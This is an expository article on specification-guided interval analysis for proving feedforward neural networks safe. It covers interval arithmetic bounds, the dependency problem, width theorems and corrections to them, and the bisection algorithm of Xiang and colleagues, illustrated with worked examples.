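# Specification-guided interval analysis for proving neural networks safe

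## What does it take to prove that a network's outputs are safe?

Specification-guided interval analysis is a method for proving that a neural network never produces a forbidden output on a given range of inputs. It belongs to neural network verification, a young branch of computer science that applies mathematical proof to trained networks. The need for such proofs arose when engineers began to consider networks for aircraft, cars and other machines in which a wrong output can injure someone. A network's numbers come from training examples rather than a programmer's reasoning, so nobody can establish its behaviour by reading them. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) sets out the method for networks with any of the common activation functions. The method computes ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs,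 compares them with the forbidden region, and divides the inputs further only where the comparison is inconclusive.

### The network and the specification

A feedforward network is a function built in layers. A list of numbers enters at one end, passes through each layer once, and leaves as another list of numbers; there are no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function φ. In symbols, neuron i turns the inputs x1, …, xn into

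yi = φ(wi1·x1 + … + win·xn + bi).

Training chooses the weights and biases, and verification takes them as given. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

Most of what follows uses three activation functions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. All three are monotone, meaning they never decrease as z grows. They also make the problem difficult, because without them the layers would combine into a single linear formula, whose extreme values over a range of inputs are easy to find.

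A network small enough to work through by hand is

y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2).

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons with tanh activations, and an output neuron that subtracts the second hidden value from the first. All biases are zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5), it gives tanh(1) − tanh(0), or about 0.762.

The first step in asking whether a network is safe is to choose the inputs that matter, called the input set. The output set is every output the network produces from those inputs. Suppose the input set of the small network is the unit square, where x1 and x2 each run from 0 to 1. Raising x2 raises the first tanh and lowers the second, which is subtracted, so y grows with x2. Its smallest value is therefore 0, along the edge x2 = 0, and its largest value lies on the edge x2 = 1. Along that edge, y falls as x1 grows, because tanh flattens out away from zero and the first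 term gains less than the second. The largest value is therefore at the corner (0, 1), where y equals 2·tanh(1), or about 1.523. The output set is the interval from 0 to about 1.523. For most networks of practical interest, the output set is harder to find.

The specification is the condition that every output must meet, and the unsafe region is its complement: all the outputs that break the condition. With Y for the output set and U for the unsafe region, Xiang and colleagues call the network safe exactly when

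Y ∩ U = ∅,

that is, when the two sets have no point in common. The safety verification problem is to decide whether this holds, given the network, a closed and bounded input set, and the specification.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of its specifications requires that a network never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. Robustness specifications require that every input within a small distance of a given input receive the same label. In each case, a proof of safety shows only that the network meets the specification as written. It doesn't cover inputs outside the input set or dangers that the specification leaves out.

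### Why test runs do not settle the matter

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) argues that no finite number of test runs is enough to prove a network safe. It tested a network that had learned to predict the position of the end of a two-jointed robot arm from the angles of its joints. The training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, but the specification had to hold from 60 to 120 degrees, so three quarters of the input set contained no training data. The specification required the predicted position to stay inside a rectangle. It did so in all 5,000 random runs, but the paper did not accept this as proof that the network was safe.

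That was the right call, because a clean record can be the likely result even when a network is unsafe. Suppose the unsafe outputs all come from a patch covering one ten-thousandth of the input set. If the 5,000 inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that they all miss the patch is 0.9999^5000, or about 61 percent.

Under the same uniform draw, 5,000 clean runs do support a weaker claim, with 95 percent confidence, that unsafe inputs fill less than about 0.06 percent of the input set. That may be enough for some purposes, but it is of little use where an adversary picks the inputs or where a machine can settle into the unsafe region and stay there. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as a less demanding activity that gives up provable guarantees and can therefore handle larger networks.

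A network is safe only if its output is safe for every possible input. A single unsafe output in testing therefore proves the network unsafe, but safe outputs alone can't prove it safe, however many there are, because they don't show what happens between the tested inputs. If one also knew how far the output could move around each tested input, the tests would together prove safety. Xiang and colleagues took this approach in the 2017 paper, computing a bound on that movement around every point of a grid.

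### Enclosures and boxes

A bound of this kind produces an enclosure, which is any set guaranteed to contain the whole output set. Computing the output set itself is usually out of reach, but an enclosure can be enough. Write E for the enclosure. The argument takes two lines:

Suppose Y ⊆ E and E ∩ U = ∅. Then every output lies in E, and no point of E lies in U, so no output lies in U.

The small network's output is the difference of two tanh values. Each value lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between −2 and 2 for any input. The interval [−2, 2] is therefore an enclosure, and finding it takes no further computation. If outputs of 2.5 and above are unsafe, this enclosure is enough to prove the network safe.

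If the unsafe region were moved down to begin at 1.6, the enclosure [−2, 2] would overlap it and the proof would fail. The network would still be safe, since its output never exceeds 1.523 on the unit square, but the enclosure would be too wide to show it. An overlap therefore doesn't prove that a network is unsafe, because it may consist entirely of points that the network never reaches. It doesn't prove that the network is safe either. If the unsafe region began at 1.5, the same enclosure would overlap it, and the network would be unsafe at the input (0, 1). The same problem arose with the robot arm, where a coarse enclosure extended outside the permitted rectangle and left the question open, while a finer one stayed inside and proved the network safe.

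An enclosure needs a shape that a computer can store and compare quickly, and the simplest choice is a box. An interval [a, b] contains all numbers from a to b, and its width is b − a. A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate of a vector, and its width is the length of its longest side. Suppose a network has two outputs, the first certain to lie in [0.2, 0.9] and the second in [−1, 3]. The enclosure is the box [0.2, 0.9] × [−1, 3], with sides of length 0.7 and 4, so its width is 4. Suppose also that an output is unsafe when both coordinates are at least 1. The second interval extends past 1, but the first ends at 0.9, so two comparisons are enough to show that the box contains no unsafe outputs.

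An engineer can divide the input set into pieces and compute an output box for each, instead of using one box for the whole set. Together, the boxes enclose the output set, so if none of them overlaps the unsafe region, the network is safe on the whole input set.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a safety verification problem and returns a verdict. It is sound if its verdict "safe" is never wrong, and complete if it settles every problem, given enough time.

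Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that returns "uncertain" for every instance is sound, and one that returns "safe" for every instance always gives a definite answer, but neither helps determine whether a network is safe. Soundness is the essential one for a safety argument, because verification exists to prevent a wrong "safe" answer, whereas an incomplete verifier only fails to give a definite answer in some cases.

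The two-line argument shows that any verifier that works with enclosures is sound, provided that its enclosures contain the output set. Such a verifier may still be incomplete, because a safe network's enclosure can overlap the unsafe region. The 2018 algorithm of Xiang and colleagues therefore returns either "safe" or "uncertain". By contrast, Katz and colleagues prove that the rules underlying Reluplex, their solver for ReLU networks, are both sound and complete, meaning that the rules can always lead either to an input that violates the specification or to a proof that there is none.

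### The price of an exact answer

Complete verification is computationally hard. Katz and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks with linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

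Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out gaps in the original proof. One of its building blocks is meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it allows every value in between. They repair the proof and show that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their construction starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or not b or c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. Two ReLU neurons per variable compute max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Their sum is the distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Another neuron for each clause computes, in the example, max(0,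 1 − a − (1 − b) − c). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. The output neuron adds up all the distances and subtracts all the clause values.

With k variables, the output cannot exceed k/2, and it reaches k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If an output of k/2 counts as unsafe, the network is unsafe exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network is safe could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

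Deciding whether a network has an unsafe output is NP-complete, and a single input that produces one is a short certificate that the network is unsafe. Deciding whether all outputs are safe is the opposite question, which Sälzer and Lange place among the co-NP-complete problems. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would always be available for those problems, and a proof of safety may have to cover a great many cases.

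The cases come from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through or returns zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, and the aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

This theorem describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex skipped most of the combinations. In one test it proved a specification for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks, and its nested case distinctions went, on average, no deeper than 47 levels. Even so, the 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four networks. The theorem covers only piecewise-linear activations, not tanh or logistic functions, but that is no reason to expect networks that use those functions to be easier to verify.

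Unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, every sound verifier for ReLU networks must either take impractically long on some instances or leave some undecided. Interval analysis leaves some undecided. How often it returns "uncertain" for a safe network depends largely on how much wider its boxes are than the true range of the outputs.

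## How does interval arithmetic bound a network's outputs, and why are the bounds too wide?

Interval arithmetic is arithmetic with ranges in place of numbers. Ramon Moore introduced it in 1959 to control errors in computed results, as Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen recount in *Introduction to Interval Analysis* (2002). If an engineer knows a measurement only to within some tolerance, they can calculate with the whole range of possible values and get a range that is certain to contain the right answer. A verifier treats the input set the same way, as one very imprecise measurement.

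The rules for sums and differences come from asking how small and how large the result can be:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Multiplying [a, b] by a fixed number t gives [ta, tb] when t is positive or zero and [tb, ta] when t is negative. Bounding a feedforward network's outputs requires only these rules and one for the activation function.

### The rule for one layer

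Suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 1), where x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 lies in [0.5, 2]. The weight on x1 is positive and the weight on x2 is negative, so the sum inside is smallest when x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, where it equals 0 − 6 + 1 = −5. It is largest when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where it equals 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to these two sums gives the range of the neuron's output, [0, 1.5].

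The general rule works the same way. Suppose that input j runs from lj to uj. For a lower bound on neuron i, take the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight, add the bias, and apply the activation function:

lower bound = φ(pi1 + … + pin + bi), where pij = wij·lj if wij ≥ 0, and wij·uj if wij < 0.

The upper bound is the mirror image:

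upper bound = φ(qi1 + … + qin + bi), where qij = wij·uj if wij ≥ 0, and wij·lj if wij < 0.

Xiang and colleagues start from the neuron's exact minimum and maximum over the input box. Finding them can be a hard optimisation problem for an arbitrary function, but they use monotonicity to reduce it to these two sums. (A non-monotone activation needs a different last step.) The interval is exact for a single neuron because the neuron reaches both bounds. Each sum comes from a corner of the box, which is itself a possible input.

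The 2018 paper misprints this rule. Its equations 14 and 15, and the layer-by-layer versions in equations 19 and 20, leave out φ and bound only the weighted sum. As printed, they are unsound. For example, a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum runs from −6 to −1 always outputs 0, but the printed formulas give [−6, −1], which does not contain 0. The omission is clearly a typo, because the sentence before the equations applies φ to both ends of the interval. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) prints the same formulas with φ included.

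There is a second way to write the rule, which is often more convenient in code. Describe each interval by its centre m = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. For a whole layer, with W for the table of weights (the weight matrix) and b for the list of biases, compute

μ = W·m + b and ρ = |W|·r,

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. The weighted sums then lie between μ − ρ and μ + ρ, and the layer's output box runs from φ(μ − ρ) to φ(μ + ρ). The two forms agree because moving an input by up to rj in either direction moves the sum by up to |wij|·rj, whatever the sign of the weight.

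Interval arithmetic is attractive largely because it takes little computation. Running the network on one input takes one multiplication per weight and one evaluation of φ per neuron. The interval calculation takes two of each, so bounding the outputs over an entire box, which contains infinitely many inputs, takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### From one layer to the whole network

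Interval arithmetic bounds a deeper network one layer at a time, using the box computed for each layer as the input box for the next. The claim is that the final box encloses the output set.

The proof is by induction over the layers. Every permitted input lies in the input box, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds up to some layer, and let h1, …, hn be the values that a permitted input produces there. Each hj lies between lj and uj, so wij·hj lies between pij and qij. Summing these products and adding the bias preserves the inequalities, and so does applying φ, because φ never decreases. The value of neuron i in the next layer therefore lies between its two bounds, so the claim holds for every layer up to the output.

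Xiang and colleagues reach the same result from two general properties. First, when every input interval has width zero, the interval calculation gives exactly the network's output. Second, the calculation is inclusion monotonic, which means that a smaller box inside the input box never produces an output box that extends outside the original output box. Enclosure follows because a single input x is a box of width zero inside the input box, so its output must lie inside the output box.

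Both properties are necessary. A procedure that returns only the function's value at the midpoint of the input interval agrees with the function on single points, but on wider intervals it encloses almost none of the function's values. In *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, Brucker and Stell (2025) prove the one-line result for functions of one variable in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They call the result the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.

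Inclusion monotonicity also lets a verifier cut an input box in two without making the bounds worse, because the output boxes of both halves lie inside the output box of the whole. Cutting can still waste time if it doesn't tighten the bounds.

The small network from the previous section, y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) on the unit square, takes three steps by hand:

- The sums inside the two hidden neurons are [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2] and [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].
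- Applying tanh to the ends gives [0, 0.964] and [−0.762, 0.762].
- The output neuron subtracts one from the other, which gives [0 − 0.762, 0.964 + 0.762] = [−0.762, 1.726].

The centre-and-radius form gives the same box. Both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the hidden sums have centres 1 and 0, both with radius 1.

The new enclosure is tighter than the earlier one, [−2, 2], but still much wider than the true range, [0, 1.523].

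### Where the excess comes from

Xiang and colleagues measure how loose an enclosure is by its excess width, which is its width minus the width of the true range. For the small network, the excess width is 2.487 − 1.523 = 0.964, so more than a third of the enclosure consists of values that the network never produces.

For networks with several outputs, this measure counts only a box's longest side, so it may miss looseness on a shorter side. If the true ranges of two outputs have widths 4 and 1, and the enclosure has sides of 4 and 3, the excess width is zero even though the second interval is three times as wide as the true range. That interval could still cause a false alarm if the unsafe region depends on the second output.

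The two hidden intervals in the example are exact, and the subtraction rule gives the exact range of a difference when the two quantities vary independently. The output bound is too wide because the hidden neurons share their inputs, so they don't vary independently.

No input produces either end of the enclosure, because each end would require x1 to be 0 and 1 at once. For the network to output the lower end, −0.762, the first hidden neuron must output 0 and the second 0.762. The first does so only at (x1, x2) = (0, 0), and the second only at (1, 0). For the upper end, the first neuron must output 0.964, which requires the input (1, 1), and the second must output −0.762, which requires (0, 1).

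Mathematicians call this the dependency problem. Its simplest case is x − x, which is always 0. Caprani and colleagues give the interval version, [1, 2] − [1, 2] = [−1, 1]. The endpoints don't indicate that both intervals stand for the same number, so the subtraction rule has to allow for the first being 1 while the second is 2.

The problem comes from how a formula is written, so rewriting the formula can sometimes remove it. For x(1 − x) with x in [0, ½], interval arithmetic gives [0, ½]·[½, 1] = [0, ½], which is twice as wide as the true range [0, ¼]. The same function can be written as ¼ − (x − ½)², where x appears only once, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range [0, ¼]. A trained network can rarely be rewritten this way, because each input feeds many neurons, each neuron feeds many others, and no one knows a simpler formula.

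Plotting the hidden layer shows the same loss. As the input moves over the unit square, the pair of sums (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) fills a tilted square of area 2, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The box around it, [0, 2] × [−1, 1], has area 4. Half of the box therefore consists of pairs that no input can produce, but the next layer's bounds must still cover them.

There is also an exact description of what interval arithmetic computes. Give each neuron its own private copy of every value it receives, and let all the copies vary independently. The enclosure is the exact range of that larger network. In the example, it is the range of

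tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1′ − x2),

where x1 and x1′ both run over [0, 1] but need not be equal. The input x2 doesn't need a second copy, because both neurons want the same end of it.

This happens because of the signs of the weights along the paths from input to output. Raising x2 raises the first hidden value, which the output neuron adds, and lowers the second, which it subtracts, so both effects raise y. Raising x1 raises both hidden values, but the output neuron adds one and subtracts the other, so the effects oppose each other. If all the paths from each input to an output affect it in the same direction, the output reaches each bound at a single corner of the input box and the enclosure is exact. A network with no negative weights has this property, but ordinary training produces weights of both signs.

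When weights have mixed signs, the excess width usually grows with depth. Removing the activations from the small network leaves (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which runs from 0 to 2. Applied layer by layer, interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. This range is twice as wide because the calculation adds the widths of the two x1 terms, even though those terms cancel in the formula.

Suppose a network without activations has n neurons in each layer, and each weight is randomly 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each further layer multiplies the widths of the intervals by n, but it multiplies the true ranges by only about √n because of cancellation. With ten neurons per layer, the intervals therefore become about three times wider relative to the true ranges with every layer.

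Activations like tanh limit this growth, since no hidden interval can become wider than [−1, 1]. But once the hidden intervals are close to [−1, 1], the enclosure gives little more information than the [−2, 2] bound available without any computation. ReLU has no upper limit, so its intervals can keep growing.

### A limit on the width

How wide can the enclosure become? Xiang and colleagues give a bound for a network with L layers:

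width of enclosure ≤ ξ^L × ‖W1‖ × … × ‖WL‖ × width of input box.

Here ξ is an upper bound on the slope of the activation functions. It is 1 for ReLU and tanh, and ¼ for the logistic function. ‖W‖ is a norm of the weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can enlarge a vector. The paper doesn't specify which norm, and neither does the 2020 paper that repeats the theorem. This matters because the bound is true for one standard norm and false for another.

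It is true for the maximum row sum, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. Each row holds one neuron's weights, so this is the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the layer.

The proof tracks the width of the intervals through each layer. For intervals X and Y, the width of aX + bY is |a| times the width of X plus |b| times the width of Y, an identity that Brucker and Stell also verify in Isabelle. The width of the interval for a neuron's weighted sum is therefore at most the neuron's row sum times the width of the incoming box. The bias shifts the interval without widening it, and the activation multiplies the width by at most ξ. So one layer multiplies the width of a box by at most ξ‖W‖, and multiplying these factors over all the layers gives the theorem.

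For the small network, the two hidden neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output neuron has weights (1, −1). The absolute values in each row sum to 2. The slope bound is 1 for both tanh and the linear output neuron, and the unit square has width 1, so the enclosure can be at most 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 wide. Its actual width is only 2.487 because tanh flattens away from zero. On a small square around the origin, tanh is nearly a straight line with slope 1, so the bound is nearly exact. For a square with side 0.1, the enclosure is 0.399 wide and the bound is 0.4.

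The formula uses a single slope bound ξ for the whole network, which can make the output bound looser than necessary. A network with logistic hidden neurons and a linear output has to use ξ = 1, even though the logistic functions narrow their input intervals by a factor of at least four. Using each layer's own slope bound in the product gives a tighter bound by the same proof.

#### Why the norm matters

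Many engineers would use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. Matlab, the software used for the paper's experiments, computes this norm by default. The theorem is false with the spectral norm, as the small network shows. Both of its spectral norms are √2, so the theorem would limit the enclosure's width to √2 × √2 = 2, but the width is 2.487.

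The spectral norm depends on the signs of the weights. In the small network, the signs make the two hidden neurons respond to different directions of movement, which limits the overall stretch. The interval widths don't reflect this because they are computed from |W| rather than W. Removing the minus signs from the hidden layer raises its spectral norm from √2 to 2 but leaves the row sums of |W| unchanged.

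Xiang and colleagues derive a second theorem from the first, which limits the excess width by the same product. The true range can't have negative width, so the excess width is never larger than the width of the enclosure. In the small network, the excess width of 0.964 happens to stay below the spectral figure of 2, so a larger example is necessary to show that this theorem fails too. Take four inputs between 0 and 1 and four linear hidden neurons:

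- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4
- x1 − x2 + x3 − x4
- x1 + x2 − x3 − x4
- x1 − x2 − x3 + x4

If the output neuron adds up the hidden neurons, everything except x1 cancels, so the output is 4·x1 and its true range has width 4. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of the hidden neurons' intervals, which are 4 each, so the enclosure has width 16 and the excess width is 12. The two layers' spectral norms are both 2, and their product would limit the excess width to 4, which is less than the actual excess. The row sums are both 4, and their product gives a correct limit of 16.

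#### The lemma behind the theorem

The published proof has a gap in its second step. Xiang and colleagues first show that the network satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. That multiple is the product in the theorem, and this step is correct for any of the usual norms. They then apply a lemma, which they attribute to a textbook on interval analysis. As they state it, if a function satisfies a Lipschitz condition with some constant, the width of its interval extension is at most that constant times the width of the input.

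The expression x − x is a counterexample. It always equals 0, so it satisfies the condition with constant 0, and the lemma would require an enclosure of width 0. But on [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], which has width 2. Even with a constant of 1, the lemma would allow a width of at most 1.

The lemma also fails for the small network, so the failure is not limited to contrived formulas. Let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the network's two tanh functions at some input, both between 0 and 1. The slope of y is s1 − s2 in the direction of x1 and s1 + s2 in the direction of x2. The absolute values of these two slopes add up to twice the larger of s1 and s2, which is at most 2. So if neither input changes by more than d, the output changes by at most 2d. The lemma would then limit the enclosure on the unit square to a width of 2, but its actual width is 2.487.

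The exact range of a function does obey such a limit, provided that the Lipschitz condition measures distance by the largest coordinate difference. Any two inputs in the box differ by at most its width in each coordinate, so their outputs differ by at most the constant times that width. The lemma wrongly extends this limit from the exact range to whatever enclosure interval arithmetic produces.

Applying the limit to one layer at a time fixes this. Within a layer, each neuron uses each incoming value once, so its interval is exact and the limit holds. The factors for successive layers then multiply. Brucker and Stell take a similar approach. They define a Lipschitz condition for the interval calculation itself, which requires the output width to be at most a constant times the input width. Following Moore, they then prove that the constants multiply when one calculation feeds into another.

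Xiang and colleagues repeated the lemma unchanged in 2020. The error does not affect any "safe" verdict, because the verifier compares actual boxes with the unsafe region and never uses the width theorem. It affects only predictions. Someone who used spectral norms to decide how finely to divide an input set could end up with boxes that are too coarse.

### What smaller boxes achieve

With row sums, the theorem guarantees what the method needs, that the excess width goes to zero at least in proportion to the width of the input box. The network's weights and slopes are fixed, so the product of the norms and slope bounds is a constant. If the box is ten times narrower, the limit on the excess width is ten times lower.

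This is an instance of Moore's general result that cutting the inputs into ever smaller pieces makes interval bounds converge to the true range, as long as the calculation is inclusion monotone and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for intervals. Brucker and Stell's main result is a machine-checked proof of that convergence.

The small network follows the pattern closely. The table gives its enclosure on three squares that share the centre (0.5, 0.5).

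| Side of the square | Width of enclosure | Width of true range | Excess width | Limit from row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.487 | 1.523 | 0.964 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2835 | 0.1993 | 0.0842 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0284 | 0.0200 | 0.0084 | 0.04 |

The excess width falls by a factor of about ten each time the square shrinks, but the ratio between the enclosure and the true range hardly improves. The enclosure is 63 percent too wide on the unit square and still 42 percent too wide on both smaller squares. Around the origin, it stays about twice as wide as the true range, however small the square.

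This is typical of the plain interval calculation. Even on a very small box, where the network is almost linear, the opposing paths from x1 add their widths when they should cancel. Shrinking the box reduces the absolute error but doesn't remove its cause. That reduction is enough for a safety proof, because the output bounds for a small box can be 42 percent too wide and still not reach the unsafe region.

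The guarantee also extends to a whole input set cut into cells. If each cell has width s, and γ is the product of the norms and slope bounds, then each cell's output box has width at most γs and contains at least one true output. Every point in the box is therefore within γs of a true output, measured by the largest coordinate difference. For the small network, γ is 4, so with cells of width 0.01, every point in the boxes is within 0.04 of a true output.

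Within the plain interval calculation, narrowing the input box is the only way to tighten the bounds, but it takes more time because there are more boxes to check. With two inputs, making the boxes ten times narrower on each side means 100 times as many of them, and with six inputs it means a million times as many. Xiang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that narrowing the input box is the only way to get a less conservative result by any method, but the theorem only gives an upper limit and doesn't rule out other improvements. A verifier could preserve some of the cancellation by keeping the bounds as functions of the inputs from layer to layer, which is the idea behind linear relaxation.

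## How does the specification decide which boxes to cut?

Narrow input boxes give tight bounds on a network's outputs, but if the whole input set is cut into narrow boxes, most of that work is unnecessary. Where the outputs lie far from the unsafe region, even loose bounds don't overlap it. Xiang and colleagues therefore start with one box around the whole input set and bisect a box only if its output bounds overlap the unsafe region. The inputs in such a box may all be safe, but the bounds don't prove it.

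### The algorithm line by line

Algorithm 1 of the 2018 paper takes the network, the input set X, the specification and a tolerance ε. The tolerance is a positive number that sets how narrow a doubtful box may become before the algorithm gives up. The algorithm keeps a list M of boxes it still has to check, each with its enclosure, and works as follows:

1. Find the smallest box that contains X, compute its enclosure, and put the pair in M (lines 1 to 4).
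2. As long as M is not empty, select an entry and remove it from M (lines 5 and 6).
3. If the enclosure misses the unsafe region, discard the box and go back to step 2 (lines 7 and 8).
4. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region and the box is wider than ε, bisect the box. For each half that contains a point of X, compute the enclosure and add the pair to M (lines 10 to 17).
5. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region and the box is no wider than ε, stop and return "Uncertain" (lines 18 and 19).
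6. Once M is empty, return "Safe" (line 23).

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to select an entry in line 6 or which side to cut in line 11. Neither choice can cause a wrong "Safe", but both affect the running time.

Line 13 checks whether a half contains a point of X, which matters only when X is not itself a box. If X is a disc, about a fifth of the square around it lies outside the disc, and the algorithm drops any half that is entirely outside. It keeps boxes that are partly inside, so it sometimes has to prove safety for inputs slightly outside X.

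Xiang and colleagues write that the algorithm checks for an empty intersection within a predefined tolerance. The tolerance applies to the width of input boxes and plays no part in discarding them, so a "Safe" verdict is exact whatever the tolerance.

### The small network again

Take the network y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) on the unit square, and let every output of −0.25 or less be unsafe. The network is safe, because its true outputs run from 0 to about 1.523. On a box where x1 runs from a to b and x2 runs from c to d, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound

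tanh(a + c) − tanh(b − c).

The box is doubtful if this number is −0.25 or less. Each cut bisects the longest side, or the x1 side if the sides are equal.

The unit square has a lower bound of −0.762, so the algorithm cuts x1. The left half has a bound of −0.462 and the right half −0.299, so both are still doubtful. Each half is taller than it is wide, so the algorithm cuts x2. This settles the two upper quarters, whose bounds are 0.462 and 0.299. The two lower quarters keep the bounds of the halves they came from, since d doesn't appear in the formula. The algorithm cuts x1 again in each of them, and all four resulting boxes have bounds above −0.25. M is then empty and the verdict is "Safe".

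| x1 | x2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.245 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.217 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.173 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.126 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.299 |

The proof ends with six boxes but takes 11 evaluations of the interval formula, one for the unit square and two for each of the five bisections.

A uniform grid needs 16 square cells. If the cells have side s, the cell at the origin has the lowest bound, −tanh(s). This is −0.322 for a 3 × 3 grid, which is too low, and −0.245 for a 4 × 4 grid, which is high enough. Half of the 16 cells lie in the upper half of the square, where two boxes are enough.

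However, the comparison depends on the shape of the cells. Four upright strips of width 0.25 would also prove the network safe, since cutting x2 doesn't improve the bounds that matter here. The longest-side rule cuts x2 anyway, so a better choice of side can save as much work as using the specification does.

Moving the unsafe region changes the amount of work, even though the network and the inputs stay the same:

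| Unsafe outputs | Final boxes | Evaluations | Cells in the smallest square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y ≤ −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| y ≤ −0.25 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| y ≤ −0.1 | 22 | 43 | 100 |

### From finding a minimum to checking a specification

The idea of cutting selectively is much older than neural network verification. Madsen and Skelboe recount in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization* that Moore's 1966 book describes how to approximate the range of a function of n variables by cutting each side of the input box into N equal parts. The excess width is then at most proportional to 1/N, but the calculation takes N^n evaluations.

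In 1974 Skelboe proposed refining only the cells that determine the ends of the range. Madsen and Skelboe compare the number of evaluations needed by this selective method and by uniform refinement, using a more accurate interval formula whose excess shrinks with the square of the cell width. For n variables and an error of ε, the uniform method takes about (K/ε)^(n/2) evaluations, where K is a constant. The selective method takes a constant times 2^n·log2(K/ε), provided the function reaches its extremes only at finitely many isolated points. With two variables, making the error 100 times smaller multiplies the number of evaluations by 100 for the uniform method, but adds only a fixed number for the selective method.

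Skelboe's method is now known as the Moore–Skelboe algorithm. In the basic version that van Emden and Moa describe in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, the algorithm sorts the boxes by lower bound and always splits the one with the lowest. It stops when that box's enclosure is narrow enough. The function's minimum must lie in this enclosure. It is at least the enclosure's lower bound, because no other box has a smaller one, and at most the upper bound, because the function doesn't exceed that bound anywhere in the box.

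Moore–Skelboe also works on small neural networks. Godard, Jaulin and Massé (2024), in *Interval-based validation of a nonlinear estimator*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons to estimate a position from noisy distances to three landmarks. They used the algorithm to find the largest possible error by minimising the negative of the error. For positions in a 20 × 20 square and distance errors of up to 0.2, they proved that the estimate is within 1.7 of the true position. They warn that the result gets more pessimistic as the estimator becomes more complex.

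For a network with one output and a threshold, Algorithm 1 cuts the same boxes as a Moore–Skelboe search that stops earlier. If Moore–Skelboe ran on the small network with the same rule for cutting and stopped once the lowest bound rose above −0.25, it would cut the same five boxes and end with the same six, because it would cut every box with a bound of −0.25 or less and no others. To find the minimum itself, it would have to keep cutting along the whole bottom edge of the square, where y is 0.

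Xiang and colleagues add a stopping test for unsafe regions of any shape in a space of several outputs, where there is no single "lowest" value to search for. The verifier ReluVal had already used bisection of inputs to prove properties of ReLU networks in April 2018, but their Algorithm 1 works for any monotone activation.

### Soundness and termination

The proof of soundness shows that every input in X always lies either in a box that is still in M or in a discarded box whose enclosure misses the unsafe region. This holds at the start because a single box in M contains all of X. Discarding a box in step 3 moves its inputs from M to the discarded boxes. Bisecting a box keeps its inputs in M because the two halves cover the box and the algorithm drops a half only if it contains no point of X.

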